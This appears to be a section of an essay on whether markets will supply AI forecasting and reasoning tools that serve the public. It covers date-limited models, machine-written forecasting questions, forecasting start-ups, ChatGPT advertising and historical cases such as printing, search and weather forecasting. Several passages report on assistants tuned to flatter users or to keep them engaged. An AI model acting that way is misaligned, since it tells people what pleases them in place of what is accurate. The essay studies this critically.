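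Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 2015 cutoff would allow a much stronger model, since far more text is available, but someone would have to pay for a large training run that included nothing from the past decade.

Most uses so far have been in finance and economics, often to measure how much of a model's apparent foresight comes from memory. Yan and colleagues had models predict the next day's share prices from news headlines. The predictive signal was about a sixth stronger when the model's training data included the period it was predicting. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models a date and asked about economic growth. In some cases, even models that could not have known the answer ranked a strong period above a weak one 64 per cent of the time,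 because they had picked up general patterns about eras. Using 50 per cent as the baseline would have wrongly suggested that these models remembered the answer.

Finnveden's purpose was to compare ways of reasoning about the next ten years, and none of this work does that. Levine and colleagues came closest by measuring how surprising later events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

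Even a strong date-limited model would have only one history to learn from. It could answer thousands of questions about the decade after 2013, but the pandemic would affect many of the answers, and a method that did well might suit only that decade.

### Questions written by machines

Developers have made faster progress with automatically generated forecasting questions, the other project Finnveden recommended. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) started with about 248,000 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions from each, usually with a name or a place as the answer. For example, the same method applied to a later article produced a question about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another model discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer, chose the best one left and rewrote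 any wording that gave the answer away. This process kept 52,000 of about 745,000 candidate questions.

After training on the filtered questions, a model with 8 billion weights forecast about as well as much larger commercial models from 2025. The filtering was essential because training on questions that still contained hints made the model worse at forecasting.

Questions taken from news have a bias that filtering doesn't fully remove. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that newspapers mostly report things that happened, so a forecaster who knows where the questions came from can say yes to events that would normally look very unlikely. Chandak and colleagues partly avoided this by asking questions whose answers were names instead of yes or no. But a board that wants to know whether a model will escape needs a forecaster that has also learned from the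 unreported cases in which no model escaped.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model on questions from a prediction market. The model searched an archive of dated news and made forecasts on several dates before each event, so 1,028 events gave 3,965 exercises. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible outcomes, where lower is better. Giving every outcome equal odds scored 0.771.

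Ye and colleagues used only events from the seven months after the model's release, to be sure it had not seen the outcomes. Those months were the one part of the process that more labour could not have shortened. So the third premise looks sound for short-range forecasting. Two small teams, one of them working with Amazon, built the necessary data with mostly automatic methods, and the wait was less than a year.

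### When AI does the development

The strongest defence of the third premise accepts that many inputs are missing today and argues that this will soon stop mattering. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* sets out the reasoning, although it favours deliberate work:

1. Current models are good enough for many useful tools, so the main shortage is now of effort to build them.
2. AI is taking over that effort, and may come to handle product design, the planning of experiments and the choice of what to work on.
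3. Anyone with a large computing budget can then turn it into development effort.
4. Strong tools can therefore appear quickly, however few people work on them today.

The argument doesn't require full automation, because AI that made human researchers much more productive would have a similar effect. The argument also covers most of the work in the past-casting example, since agents could date the archives, look for leaks, write the questions and run the comparisons. Someone who spent 2026 doing this by hand might save agents in 2028 only a few weeks of work.

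Forethought replies that once development effort is plentiful, the limits become computing power, trust and ground truth. A project needs computing power to run the AI researchers, carry out their experiments and perhaps train specialised models, so the best tools may belong to whoever can pay most. People also take time to decide which tools to trust, and strategic advice mostly has no ground truth to check it against.

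There is also an argument for starting some work before the agents are ready. One example is self-play, in which a model generates its own training material by competing or arguing with copies of itself. Forethought sees some chance that the right kind of self-play will be able to improve models greatly before they can invent it themselves. If so, a person who thought of it early would bring the improvement forward.

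### Delays and lasting gaps

The argument from automated development holds for interfaces, scaffolds, question generators and the collection of public data. A shortage of these only delays a tool, and the delay shrinks as agents improve. The argument also holds for computing power if the customer is an AI company, because the company already owns the computing power and only has to decide to use it.

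Getting a date-limited model also involves a delay, and a longer one. If a company realises during crunch time that it needs such a model, it has to wait for a new pretraining run, and it can't use the chips in that run for its next product. The premise holds for these models only if someone decides to train one early enough.

Some gaps would remain even with unlimited AI labour. Agents can't recover discussions that nobody recorded, read files that their owners won't share, or grade strategic advice when no reliable standard exists. The third premise is false for these inputs until people outside the development process record discussions, share files or judge the advice.

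A record of past performance is the one need that faster progress makes harder to meet. If a new model comes out every four months, each model is replaced before its first one-year forecasts can be checked. Past-casting, which tests a model on events that have already happened, can't provide a record for the newest model because its training data already includes the outcomes. A team can use past-casting to show that its method worked with an older, weaker model, and can show that its earlier tools did well. But a board that consults the newest model about the coming year has to assume that both results carry over.

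## Will the market supply reasoning tools that serve the public?

A date-limited model or an archive of a board's discussions will exist only if somebody pays for it. The redundancy objection's third premise is that companies will pay because they can sell the tools. But the people who gain most from a good public decision seldom buy the advice behind it.

Suppose $1 million of analysis would stop a government from adopting a bad licensing rule that would cost each of 100 million people $2. The analysis is worth $200 million to the country, but no citizen would pay more than $2 for it, and each benefits whether they pay or not. Economists call this a public good because one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's, and a seller can't exclude people who don't pay. The government could buy the analysis on everyone's behalf. An AI company that stood to lose $5 million under the rule could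 also afford it, but it would want arguments against the rule even if the rule were good.

The maker of a reasoning tool can charge for every use, so the tool isn't a public good, even though the better decision it leads to is. This supports the objection, because once hedge funds have paid for a forecasting tool, using it to answer a ministry's question adds little cost.

Buyers also struggle to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice, and some would rather hear that they are right. So the market could fail the public in several ways:

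- Nobody funds a tool, because the people it would help aren't the ones who would pay.
- Somebody funds it but keeps the tool or its answers private, as an advantage over rivals.
- A company offers it to everyone but designs it to please, because pleased users come back.

### The forecasting business

Companies have done more for forecasting than for any other kind of public reasoning. Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and Ben Day founded Mantic in London. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported that they had raised $4 million from investors including DRW, a trading firm. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article written by an AI agent, reported that Mantic raised another $25 million in September 2026, some of it from Microsoft's venture fund, after its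 system beat 676 people in the summer Metaculus Cup.

Preseen sells mainly to finance. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, Aditya Agarwal (2026), who led Preseen's first large funding round, lists pilots with a financial data and media company, a major asset manager and some of the world's largest hedge funds. Cassi, which has the top AI entry on ForecastBench, raised only £500,000 in its December 2025 round. Cassi's law firm, Mishcon de Reya (2025), describes the product as support for boards and commanders.

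FutureSearch sells to anybody. Alexander's forecast in July 2026 cost $8, and new users got $20 of free credit, so an official no longer needs a budget to get a forecast. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that hiring human superforecasters instead would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The large AI companies are interested too. xAI and Google DeepMind have systems that the Forecasting Research Institute ranks level with superforecasters, and Alexander expects the big companies to copy the start-ups, since little stops them. Hobbyists' success in tournaments also suggests that the start-ups are easy to imitate. Competition has already begun in finance, where Rogo and Hebbia, which sell research tools, are increasing their revenue while Anthropic moves into their market (The Information, *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms*).

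The public will probably need the large companies to supply reasoning tools, because very few people buy forecasts from specialists. FutureSearch had 3,500 registered users in August, more than two-thirds of whom had joined in the previous month, according to the job site Simplify. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

The start-ups' claims about trading profits are harder to assess. Agarwal writes that Theo Summer, before co-founding Preseen, turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander heard a similar figure and believed it. He also believed FutureSearch's claim that it was beating the stock market by 25 per cent.

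FutureSearch's claim rests on a hypothetical portfolio. *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* describes how the company forecast the finances of every firm in the S&P 500 in August 2025, then noted which shares it would buy and which it would bet against. By May 2026 the portfolio was earning 21 per cent a year more than general market movements would explain, though nine months is a short test. The analysis had cost at least $10,000. A fund with $10 million invested at that rate would gain about $2.1 million a year, yet FutureSearch has stopped actively updating the tool. It may have found a better business, but the decision doesn't suggest great confidence that the returns would last.

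### Does trading reward secrecy?

FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* compares the company's forecasts with Kalshi's prices in February 2026. Kalshi's traders put the chance that the United States would take control of part of Greenland before January 2027 at 41 per cent, and FutureSearch put it at 10 per cent. A contract that paid $1 if this didn't happen therefore cost about 59 cents. If FutureSearch was right, the contract was worth 90 cents, an expected profit of 31 cents. If FutureSearch had announced its forecast before buying and the market had moved to 15 per cent, the contract would have cost 85 cents and the expected profit would have fallen to 5 cents.

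So a trader should keep quiet until it has bought. Afterwards it benefits from publicity, because if others adopt its view, it can sell at a higher price without waiting for the outcome.

Even a secretive trader reveals some information, because its purchases move a public price. This is the best reason to think that private forecasting serves the public by accident. Kalshi also has a growing interest in being right. According to *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026), it wants to lose its reputation as a casino and has hired a former Standard Chartered executive to win business from financial institutions. Before the Federal Reserve's July meeting, the futures market put the odds that interest rates would stay the same at two in three. Kalshi's odds were up to 10 percentage points higher, and rates did stay the same. One meeting proves little, but a bank that trades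 on these odds every month will find out which source is more accurate.

Public prices are a limited substitute for public advice. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Prices also come without reasons. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so, and that a probability alone is more useful to researchers who study forecasting than to decision-makers.

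A trader makes money only if somebody else bets badly. Many people bet badly on sport, and Alexander expects future bots to compete for their money. But hardly anybody bets for fun on whether a licensing rule would drive AI training abroad. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) describes the old hope that larger markets would give society better foresight, and doubts that billions of dollars in monthly bets have done so.

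A government could fix this fairly cheaply by offering prize money to accurate traders. The prize had to be large when a good forecast took an expert several days, but if a forecast costs $8, a prize of a few thousand dollars might attract dozens of competing AI systems. Alexander thinks such markets could become far better than today's, with hundreds of agents betting on each question, including questions the public submits. Somebody would still have to choose the question and pay the prize.

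So far, the forecasting companies have not been especially secretive. FutureSearch published its forecasts for all 153 Kalshi markets it studied, along with the supporting research and code. Preseen has public pages for some of its forecasts, including one about which of several published plans for AI the future will most resemble. Publishing forecasts sacrifices only limited profit, because traders can win only so much. In a simulation using real offers from Kalshi, FutureSearch could invest only about half of an imaginary $100,000 at acceptable prices. The Kalshi winner whom Alexander interviewed said he couldn't repeat his success because his AI had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. As trading profits run out, selling forecasts becomes the better business, and sellers have to show customers some of what they can do.

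But the most valuable information may stay private. Preseen collects satellite images, procurement records, diplomatic flight patterns and even international school enrolments. Agarwal writes that in December 2025 the system detected unusual Russian flights before any public report of them. A hedge fund that pays for such a warning wants it before everyone else. Other companies sell only to investors. AlleyWatch's *KelAI Raises $5M to Build an Autonomous Research Engine for Hedge Funds* (2026) reports that KelAI aims to automate the whole cycle of investment research, and that an institutional investor already uses its signals. Rivals may copy the methods and spread them, but a fund has the most reason to keep a warning about Russian flights quiet during the days when it would be most useful to the public.

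### Can buyers recognise accuracy?

Agarwal, who has a company to promote, complains that large institutions all depend on forecasts and almost none of them track how accurate those forecasts are. A hedge fund at least sees its profits and losses, but a ministry may never connect a bad forecast with a bad result.

Most buyers don't have enough questions to tell which of two forecasting systems is more accurate. Suppose the systems' average Brier scores differ by 0.01, and the difference on any one question typically varies by about 0.1. After n questions, chance still shifts the average difference by about 0.1/√n, so a buyer needs 400 questions to reduce that shift to half the real difference. At $8 per question, testing one system would cost only $3,200, but a ministry would need 400 questions on its own subject whose answers it will soon know. With 64 questions, the effect of chance (0.0125)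 would be larger than the real difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AIA Forecaster's test on events that had not yet happened also used 64 markets, which its developers said was too few to distinguish their system's performance from the market's.

A seller can make almost any claim under these conditions. Mishcon de Reya stated in its announcement that Cassi's forecasts beat unaided human judgment by 50 per cent in early tests. Cassi's place on ForecastBench is much better evidence, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose the questions and kept the scores. Mantic and Preseen likewise use Metaculus results to impress investors.

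So the part of the market that works best depends on scoring that the competitors don't run themselves. Much of the public and charitable work on reasoning tools has also gone into measurement. Open Philanthropy paid for tests of AI forecasting, the UK's AI Security Institute studied sycophancy, and public broadcasters and Full Fact graded chatbots' answers. OpenScholar is the main exception, and commercial products soon caught up with it. Leaving measurement to public and charitable funders and building to companies is sensible if companies will build whatever buyers can recognise as good. But this division of labour counts against the strongest form of the objection, because buyers can recognise good forecasting partly thanks to people who set out to make it measurable.

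No comparable league table exists for policy advice. A consultant who tells a minister that the minister's plan will work may be right or may just be saying what the minister wants to hear, and the minister has little incentive to pay for a test that could show which.

### Who pays for a free assistant?

Most people will get their advice from a general assistant, often a free one. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that less than 200 days later the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The ads help fund a free version, which benefits the public because many of its users could not or would not pay.

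That income came to just under $1 per user per year, as ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users at the time. The figure is higher for users who see ads, because some users pay for subscriptions or live in countries without ads. Even at $4 a year, one $8 forecast would use up two years of advertising income from that user. The free assistant can therefore be quite good and still leave out the long searches and repeated runs that improve a forecast. Cheaper computation should bring these to free users eventually, but organisations that pay will have them first.

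Advertising could also distort the answers themselves, most obviously if an assistant recommended a product because its maker paid. As a precaution, OpenAI selects ads in a separate process from the one that writes the reply, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes. In the ad process, a language model infers the user's intentions from the whole conversation, and an auction then decides which ad appears, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The separation also prevents a fault in the ad service from delaying the answer.

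Keeping the two systems apart doesn't remove the incentive to keep people talking. Suppose that when an assistant corrects voters' mistaken beliefs about a licensing rule, one in fifty of them switches to a more agreeable assistant. The company loses all the income from those users, while most of the benefit from better-informed votes goes to other people. A company funded by subscriptions has this incentive too, because it loses money when users leave. Advertising strengthens it because longer and more frequent conversations leave room for more ads.

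There is little evidence so far that ads have made answers worse. Klem and Peters found that most consumer apps flatter users more than the same companies' APIs do, as one would expect if companies tune their apps to please people. But the gap was about as large for Claude as for ChatGPT, so ads can't be the main cause. OpenAI's models had also become less deferential, as measured by the Pander Score. A better test would compare the answers that otherwise similar users get with and without ads, and repeat the comparison every few months.

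Pressure on OpenAI to make its ads more effective may grow. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the expansion as an attempt to cover more of the company's AI costs. Some advertising agencies complained in August that the ads weren't working well, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI could respond by showing fewer, better-chosen ads or by making its ads harder to ignore.

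Business customers, by contrast, push AI companies towards accuracy. A bank that uses a model to analyse contracts will change supplier if the model agrees with its staff's mistakes, and the bank pays far more than $1 a year. Because AI companies build their consumer and business products on the same models, some of the accuracy that banks pay for reaches everyone. This is probably the objector's best answer to worries about engagement. It works well for errors that cost a business money, but less well for political and moral questions, where a business customer mostly wants the assistant to avoid giving offence.

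### Fact-checking, policy analysis and moral questions

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is an American think tank that wants the government to speed up useful applications of AI. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* (August 2025) argues that many of AI's benefits may come late or never because markets undersupply public goods. One of its examples is AI that repeats scientific studies to check whether the results hold up. Such checks help everyone who might have relied on a false result, but the scientists and the journal that published it have little reason to pay for them.

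Coding agents can already do much of this work, such as rerunning a study's calculations. But the work lacks a customer and often the data, and a better model won't supply either. IFP notes that many scientific datasets sit unused in government agencies and universities.

A check on a politician's claim is easier to get, because anyone can ask a free assistant, and the chatbots in Full Fact's test resisted the main falsehoods. But people who are sure of a false belief don't ask. Every day on Twitter, Alexander sees intelligent people, including some who build or invest in AI, state opinions that quickly asking an AI would correct. A social network could check every post automatically, but it would have to pay for the computation and put up with angry users, while its readers would get most of the benefit.

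Policy analysis has plenty of buyers, but many of them want a particular answer. For example, an industry group will pay for arguments against a licensing rule, and a campaign group will pay for arguments in favour of it. Cheaper AI helps both groups write better arguments, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to fund impartial analysis. The natural customers for impartial analysis would include a legislature's research service, or a finance ministry whose minister hasn't yet announced the policy.

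The large AI companies could offer impartial analysis, but they have commercial reasons to avoid contested conclusions. Alexander points out that customers react strongly to any hint of political bias, so companies have trained their assistants to avoid giving opinions on the questions where better thinking might help most. He suggests forecasting as a way around this. If a user asked how to vote, an assistant could describe what would probably happen under each candidate and leave the user to decide which outcome is better. A company could defend this approach by pointing to the assistant's forecasting record. But the assistant would have to forecast the effects of a choice, which models did badly in the Freeciv tests.

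No forecast can settle whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. AI companies would have a stake in the answer, because recognising that their models have morally relevant interests could restrict how they use and sell them. Few other customers would pay for careful work on the question. Future generations would be among those who live with a wrong answer, but they can't pay for that work now.

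Charities and governments are the obvious funders for such work, but IFP's figures suggest that neglected AI problems in general have received little money. In 2025, IFP estimated that funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment was roughly $100 million a year, a tenth of the annual rate that ChatGPT's advertising reached twelve months later. Charities that fund reasoning tools, such as Open Philanthropy, have to choose between them and that research. IFP has been looking for both money and people to build public-benefit projects, and its *The Launch Sequence* has invited proposals on a rolling basis since January 2026.

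IFP recommends waiting to build some tools. Proving mathematically that critical infrastructure software is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better models may suddenly make it affordable. IFP therefore advises governments to track the models' progress and remove slow procurement rules, so that they can buy as soon as the price falls. The same advice would suit automatic fact-checking or the replication of studies, where a buyer can tell whether the work is right. More money would not be enough for moral questions, because a charity that paid for an AI system's analysis would find it as hard as any other customer to tell whether the analysis was good.

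## Did earlier information technologies improve public judgment without targeted effort?

Printers, cable channels, search companies and social networks spread their products mainly to make money, rather than to improve public judgment. The redundancy objection holds that AI will improve public judgment as a by-product of ordinary business. If so, one might expect these earlier technologies to have done the same.

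### Access, knowledge and decisions

Claims about the effects of a technology often conflate access to information, knowledge, and good decisions. For example, a voter has access to a bill to license AI models if she can find its text within a minute, and she has knowledge of it if she can say what it requires. She decides well if she votes for the candidate whose policy would bring about more of what she wants.

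These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Someone who can look up the defence secretary's name in seconds has less reason to remember it, so access to information can rise while knowledge falls, without making decisions worse. A voter can also make worse decisions after learning many true facts that a campaign selected to make her angry.

A fair test would measure public judgment and compare similar people with and without the technology over the same period, for long enough that habits could change. Experiments can come close by paying randomly chosen people to give up a technology. But a person who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it, so these experiments can't show what public life would be like without Facebook. Hardly any studies measure how good people's decisions are, because researchers would first need a standard for a good decision.

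### What Americans knew in 1989 and 2007

Between 1989 and 2007, cable news became a main source of news in the United States and the web grew from nothing into a mass medium. Pew Research Center's *Public Knowledge of Current Affairs Little Changed by News and Information Revolutions* (2007) used a telephone survey of 1,502 adults to compare what Americans knew at the start and end of that period.

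| Share of adults who knew | 1989 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| The vice president's name | 74% | 69% |
| Their state governor's name | 74% | 66% |
| That the country imports more than it exports | 81% | 68% |
| Which party controlled the House of Representatives | 68% | 76% |
| That the chief justice was a conservative | 30% | 37% |

Pew asked the same five questions in 1989 and 2007, and people at each education level did worse in 2007. The share who got at least four right fell from 80 to 74 per cent among college graduates, from 59 to 51 among people with some college, and from 41 to 30 among everyone else. More Americans had degrees by 2007, which made the overall decline smaller. Pew's figures imply that the share for the whole public fell from about 52 per cent to 47, and would have fallen to about 42 if education levels had stayed the same.

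The decline within each group may partly reflect changes in who goes to college. If the best-informed people without degrees start going to college, but know less than the average graduate, the average falls in both groups even though nobody knows any less. News coverage also affects what people know. The largest fall in the table is for the trade deficit, which the press covered heavily in the late 1980s because of tensions with Japan. The format of a question can also change the results more than 18 years of new technology did. When asked to name Russia's president unaided, 36 per cent could do so, while 60 per cent picked Vladimir Putin from a list.

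The survey also had no comparison group, so Americans might have known even less without cable and the web. Still, it makes it unlikely that the huge increase in access produced a large increase in knowledge, unless something else was lowering knowledge about as fast.

### Experiments with search and social media

Searching online can make people more likely to believe false news, even when they search to check it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In the first, about 3,000 Americans judged popular articles within 48 hours of publication, while six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, a relative increase of 19 per cent.

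In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The third experiment used the same articles three to six months later, when fact-checks had had time to appear, and the result was about the same.

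The fifth experiment recorded the results Google returned. One false article claimed that pandemic rules were leading to an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included both words, 63 per cent returned an unreliable site, because hardly anyone except unreliable publishers used the phrase. None of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who saw unreliable results, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Since people chose their own search terms, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

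Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. Whether it helps on balance depends on what people check. If a reader checks 90 true articles and 10 false ones, those rates give her about 6.5 more correct beliefs and 0.6 more mistaken ones. But people probably check the stories that look doubtful, and in the three experiments where participants judged each article twice, searching raised belief in false news more than belief in true news. By contrast, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that searching reduced trust in misleading videos among 104 people, although they had given the videos low ratings to begin with.

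Social media seem to add a little knowledge. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen Americans deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They ended up knowing less about the news than people who stayed on Facebook, but their political views were also less polarised. The experiment couldn't show whether using Facebook made people vote more wisely.

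The second half of that finding has not replicated well. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election, offering €80 to those assigned to leave Facebook. Leaving had almost no effect on polarisation. In an earlier experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left became more hostile to other ethnic groups. When Arceneaux and colleagues pooled the studies, the estimated effect on polarisation was centred on zero.

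The effect on knowledge was more consistent but small. In the pooled results, leaving Facebook lowered political knowledge by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The French participants who left became worse at recognising true political headlines, while their belief in invented ones stayed the same. Arceneaux and colleagues also sent some of them four messages with advice such as checking claims against other sources. Any benefit had disappeared by the end of the study, so this small, deliberate effort to improve people's judgment did no better than the technology.

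Changing what the platform shows may not help much either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment on 23,377 American users during the 2020 election. Cutting their exposure to like-minded sources by about a third produced no measurable change in polarisation or belief in false claims.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) is the widest survey of the evidence. It covers 496 articles on digital media and politics, but only 24 supported conclusions about cause and effect. Digital media mostly increased political participation and knowledge, but also increased polarisation and lowered trust in institutions. The good effects were more common in emerging democracies and the bad effects in established democracies. Lower trust isn't always a sign of worse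 judgment, since people who lose faith in an authoritarian government may be seeing it more clearly.

The review's positive findings may be overstated. On outcomes such as participation, trust and knowledge, studies without public data reported 103 beneficial associations and 33 harmful ones, while studies with public data reported 19 and 14. Other researchers repeated the review with studies up to March 2024. *The evidence is piling up*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that they confirmed the general picture, but that it remained unclear how much digital media increase knowledge.

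Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues excluded voting advice applications, which help people compare their own views with the parties' positions, from their causal summary of digital media. They considered these applications a special case because they were built expressly to inform voters. The review is therefore mostly about the effects of digital media without such targeted effort. Digital media seem to bring a great deal of access to information, slightly more knowledge, and side effects that may cancel the benefit.

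### Printing, science and witches

A few decades may be too short a time to judge a technology as important as printing. In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing shaped the Renaissance, the Reformation and modern science. Scribes introduced new errors with every copy, but once a map or table of the stars was in print, scholars in different cities could correct the same version and build on it. In a passage reproduced by the website A Working Library, she called the fixity of printed text "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

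Printing spread bad ideas as effectively as good ones. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook for finding and trying witches. The theory that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy was older than printing, but before Kramer's book it had circulated mainly among theologians and inquisitors. The book told ordinary magistrates how to act on the theory, and recommended torture and hearsay evidence. Printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions by 1650. Cities in Central Europe were more likely to start witch trials if a nearby press had recently printed the book, or if neighbouring cities had held trials. Across Europe, courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Religious wars, failed harvests and weak central courts also contributed, so printing was at most one cause among several.

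Many historians now doubt that printing made knowledge reliable, even in science. Peter Stallybrass says most scholars in the field think Adrian Johns has discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Johns argued that early printed books were no more fixed or trustworthy than manuscripts, and that their effects depended on who read them and how. In a review of another historian's work, Johns describes a growing literature that rejects the idea of a printing revolution.

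If Eisenstein was right, a general technology greatly improved learning without anyone planning it, which supports the redundancy objection. But if Johns was right, people had to work to make print trustworthy. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, about two centuries after Gutenberg, and scientific societies gave members a place to repeat and dispute each other's experiments. Witch-hunters also had a way to test their theory, but it was useless because magistrates tortured suspects until they confessed, and so nearly always got results that agreed with the handbook.

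### Weather forecasting

Weather services used computers, a general technology, to improve a kind of judgment that people rely on every day. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual 2012 path eight days ahead.

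Scientists proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics around 1900, and produced the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954. A modern forecast goes roughly like this:

1. The model makes a short forecast from its last estimate of the atmosphere.
2. Software compares this forecast with new measurements and finds a starting state that fits both, a step called data assimilation.
3. The model runs many times from slightly different starting states, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the forecast is.
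4. The forecasters later compare the predictions with the actual weather and look for the causes of any errors.

The last step can be very informative. In February 2014, one centre's six-day forecast for Europe was badly wrong. Researchers traced the error back to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast with that region corrected, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

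Faster computers were essential, although *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (Bauer et al., 2015) doesn't say how much of the progress they account for. But the best data assimilation methods took more than ten years to develop, and the European centre started using them in 1997, Britain's Met Office in 2004 and the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2009. All three had powerful computers, so the delay probably came mostly from the work of developing and installing the methods. Forecasts also needed satellites. Southern hemisphere forecasts were much worse than northern ones until around 1999, when they caught up because forecasters had learned to make better use of satellite data. The review compares the facilities that forecasting needs with those of particle physics and astronomy.

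### Why economic forecasting did not keep up

Economists had the same computers, but they still rarely predict recessions. Economists at the International Monetary Fund studied 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The average private forecast made in April of the year before each recession had predicted only five of them.

| | Weather | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Well-established physics | Disputed models of behaviour that changes |
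| Measurements | Worldwide, within hours | Surveys and accounts that agencies revise for months |
| Feedback | Daily | Quarterly, with a recession every several years |
| Effect of the forecast on the outcome | None | Can change what central banks and companies do |

Economics also had institutions devoted to forecasting. Central banks, finance ministries and the IMF have employed forecasters for decades, with good data by the standards of social science and strong reasons to get it right. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that computers improve forecasts only when someone builds the right institutions. It counts equally against assuming that either technology or deliberate effort is enough. A forecast about licensing AI models is more like an economic forecast in every row of the table.

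### Wikipedia and the forecasting tournaments

Wikipedia is harder to classify. It began in 2001, when the commercial web was already large, and is now run by a non-profit. Volunteers write it under rules that require sources, and readers can see and undo every change. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts check 42 pairs of science articles. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which disputed the method.

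There is some evidence that Wikipedia affects decisions. Researchers wrote more than 150 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court rulings and published a randomly chosen half. Judges then cited the rulings in that half over 20 per cent more often than the others. The experiment couldn't show whether their judgments were any better.

Wikipedia's success was also partly an accident. Its founders had started with Nupedia, a free encyclopedia written by experts. Nupedia had a long review process and completed only about two dozen articles. In 2000, a charity that wanted to improve public knowledge would probably have funded Nupedia.

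The closest thing to a fair test is the series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. Teams led by university researchers competed to answer hundreds of questions about world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive a short training in probability or none, and to work alone or in teams.

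Everyone in the project could use the same search engines and read the same news, so the experiment measured what deliberate effort added beyond access to general technology. Less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by roughly a tenth, and working in teams also helped. Grouping the most accurate people together produced the superforecasters, against whom AI systems are now measured. But the volunteers were unusually keen, and the tournament didn't test whether their forecasts helped any official make a better decision.

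### How far the comparison applies to AI

Earlier technologies carried information and left the reasoning to people. Printing presses produced both Kramer's handbook and astronomical tables, and Google could not tell a user that "engineered" was a bad word to put in a search. A good AI assistant can choose neutral search terms, notice that five sites have copied one story, and explain why the story is doubtful. Chatbots have done better than search engines in a test on foreign propaganda. The experiments on search are therefore a poor guide to how accurate an assistant's answers will be, though they are probably a better guide to how people use a technology, such as searching for the exact headline they want to check.

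The same difference could also make AI worse than its predecessors in one respect. A book has the same text for every reader, but a sycophantic assistant can agree with each of two opposing directors.

The success stories of deliberate projects are also a biased sample. People remember weather forecasting and Wikipedia because they worked, and few remember Nupedia. Measuring how often such projects succeed would require a list of them made before the results were known, and nobody seems to have one. The known failures of general technologies are biased too, since the witch trials are more memorable than the printed textbooks that taught people arithmetic.

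Weather forecasting has recently provided evidence for both sides. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network that learned to predict the weather from past data rather than calculating it from physical equations. It beat the European centre's leading model on about 90 per cent of the measures tested, and took under a minute to make a ten-day forecast. A company using general methods had outperformed a model built on decades of specialised work, much as the bitter lesson would predict.

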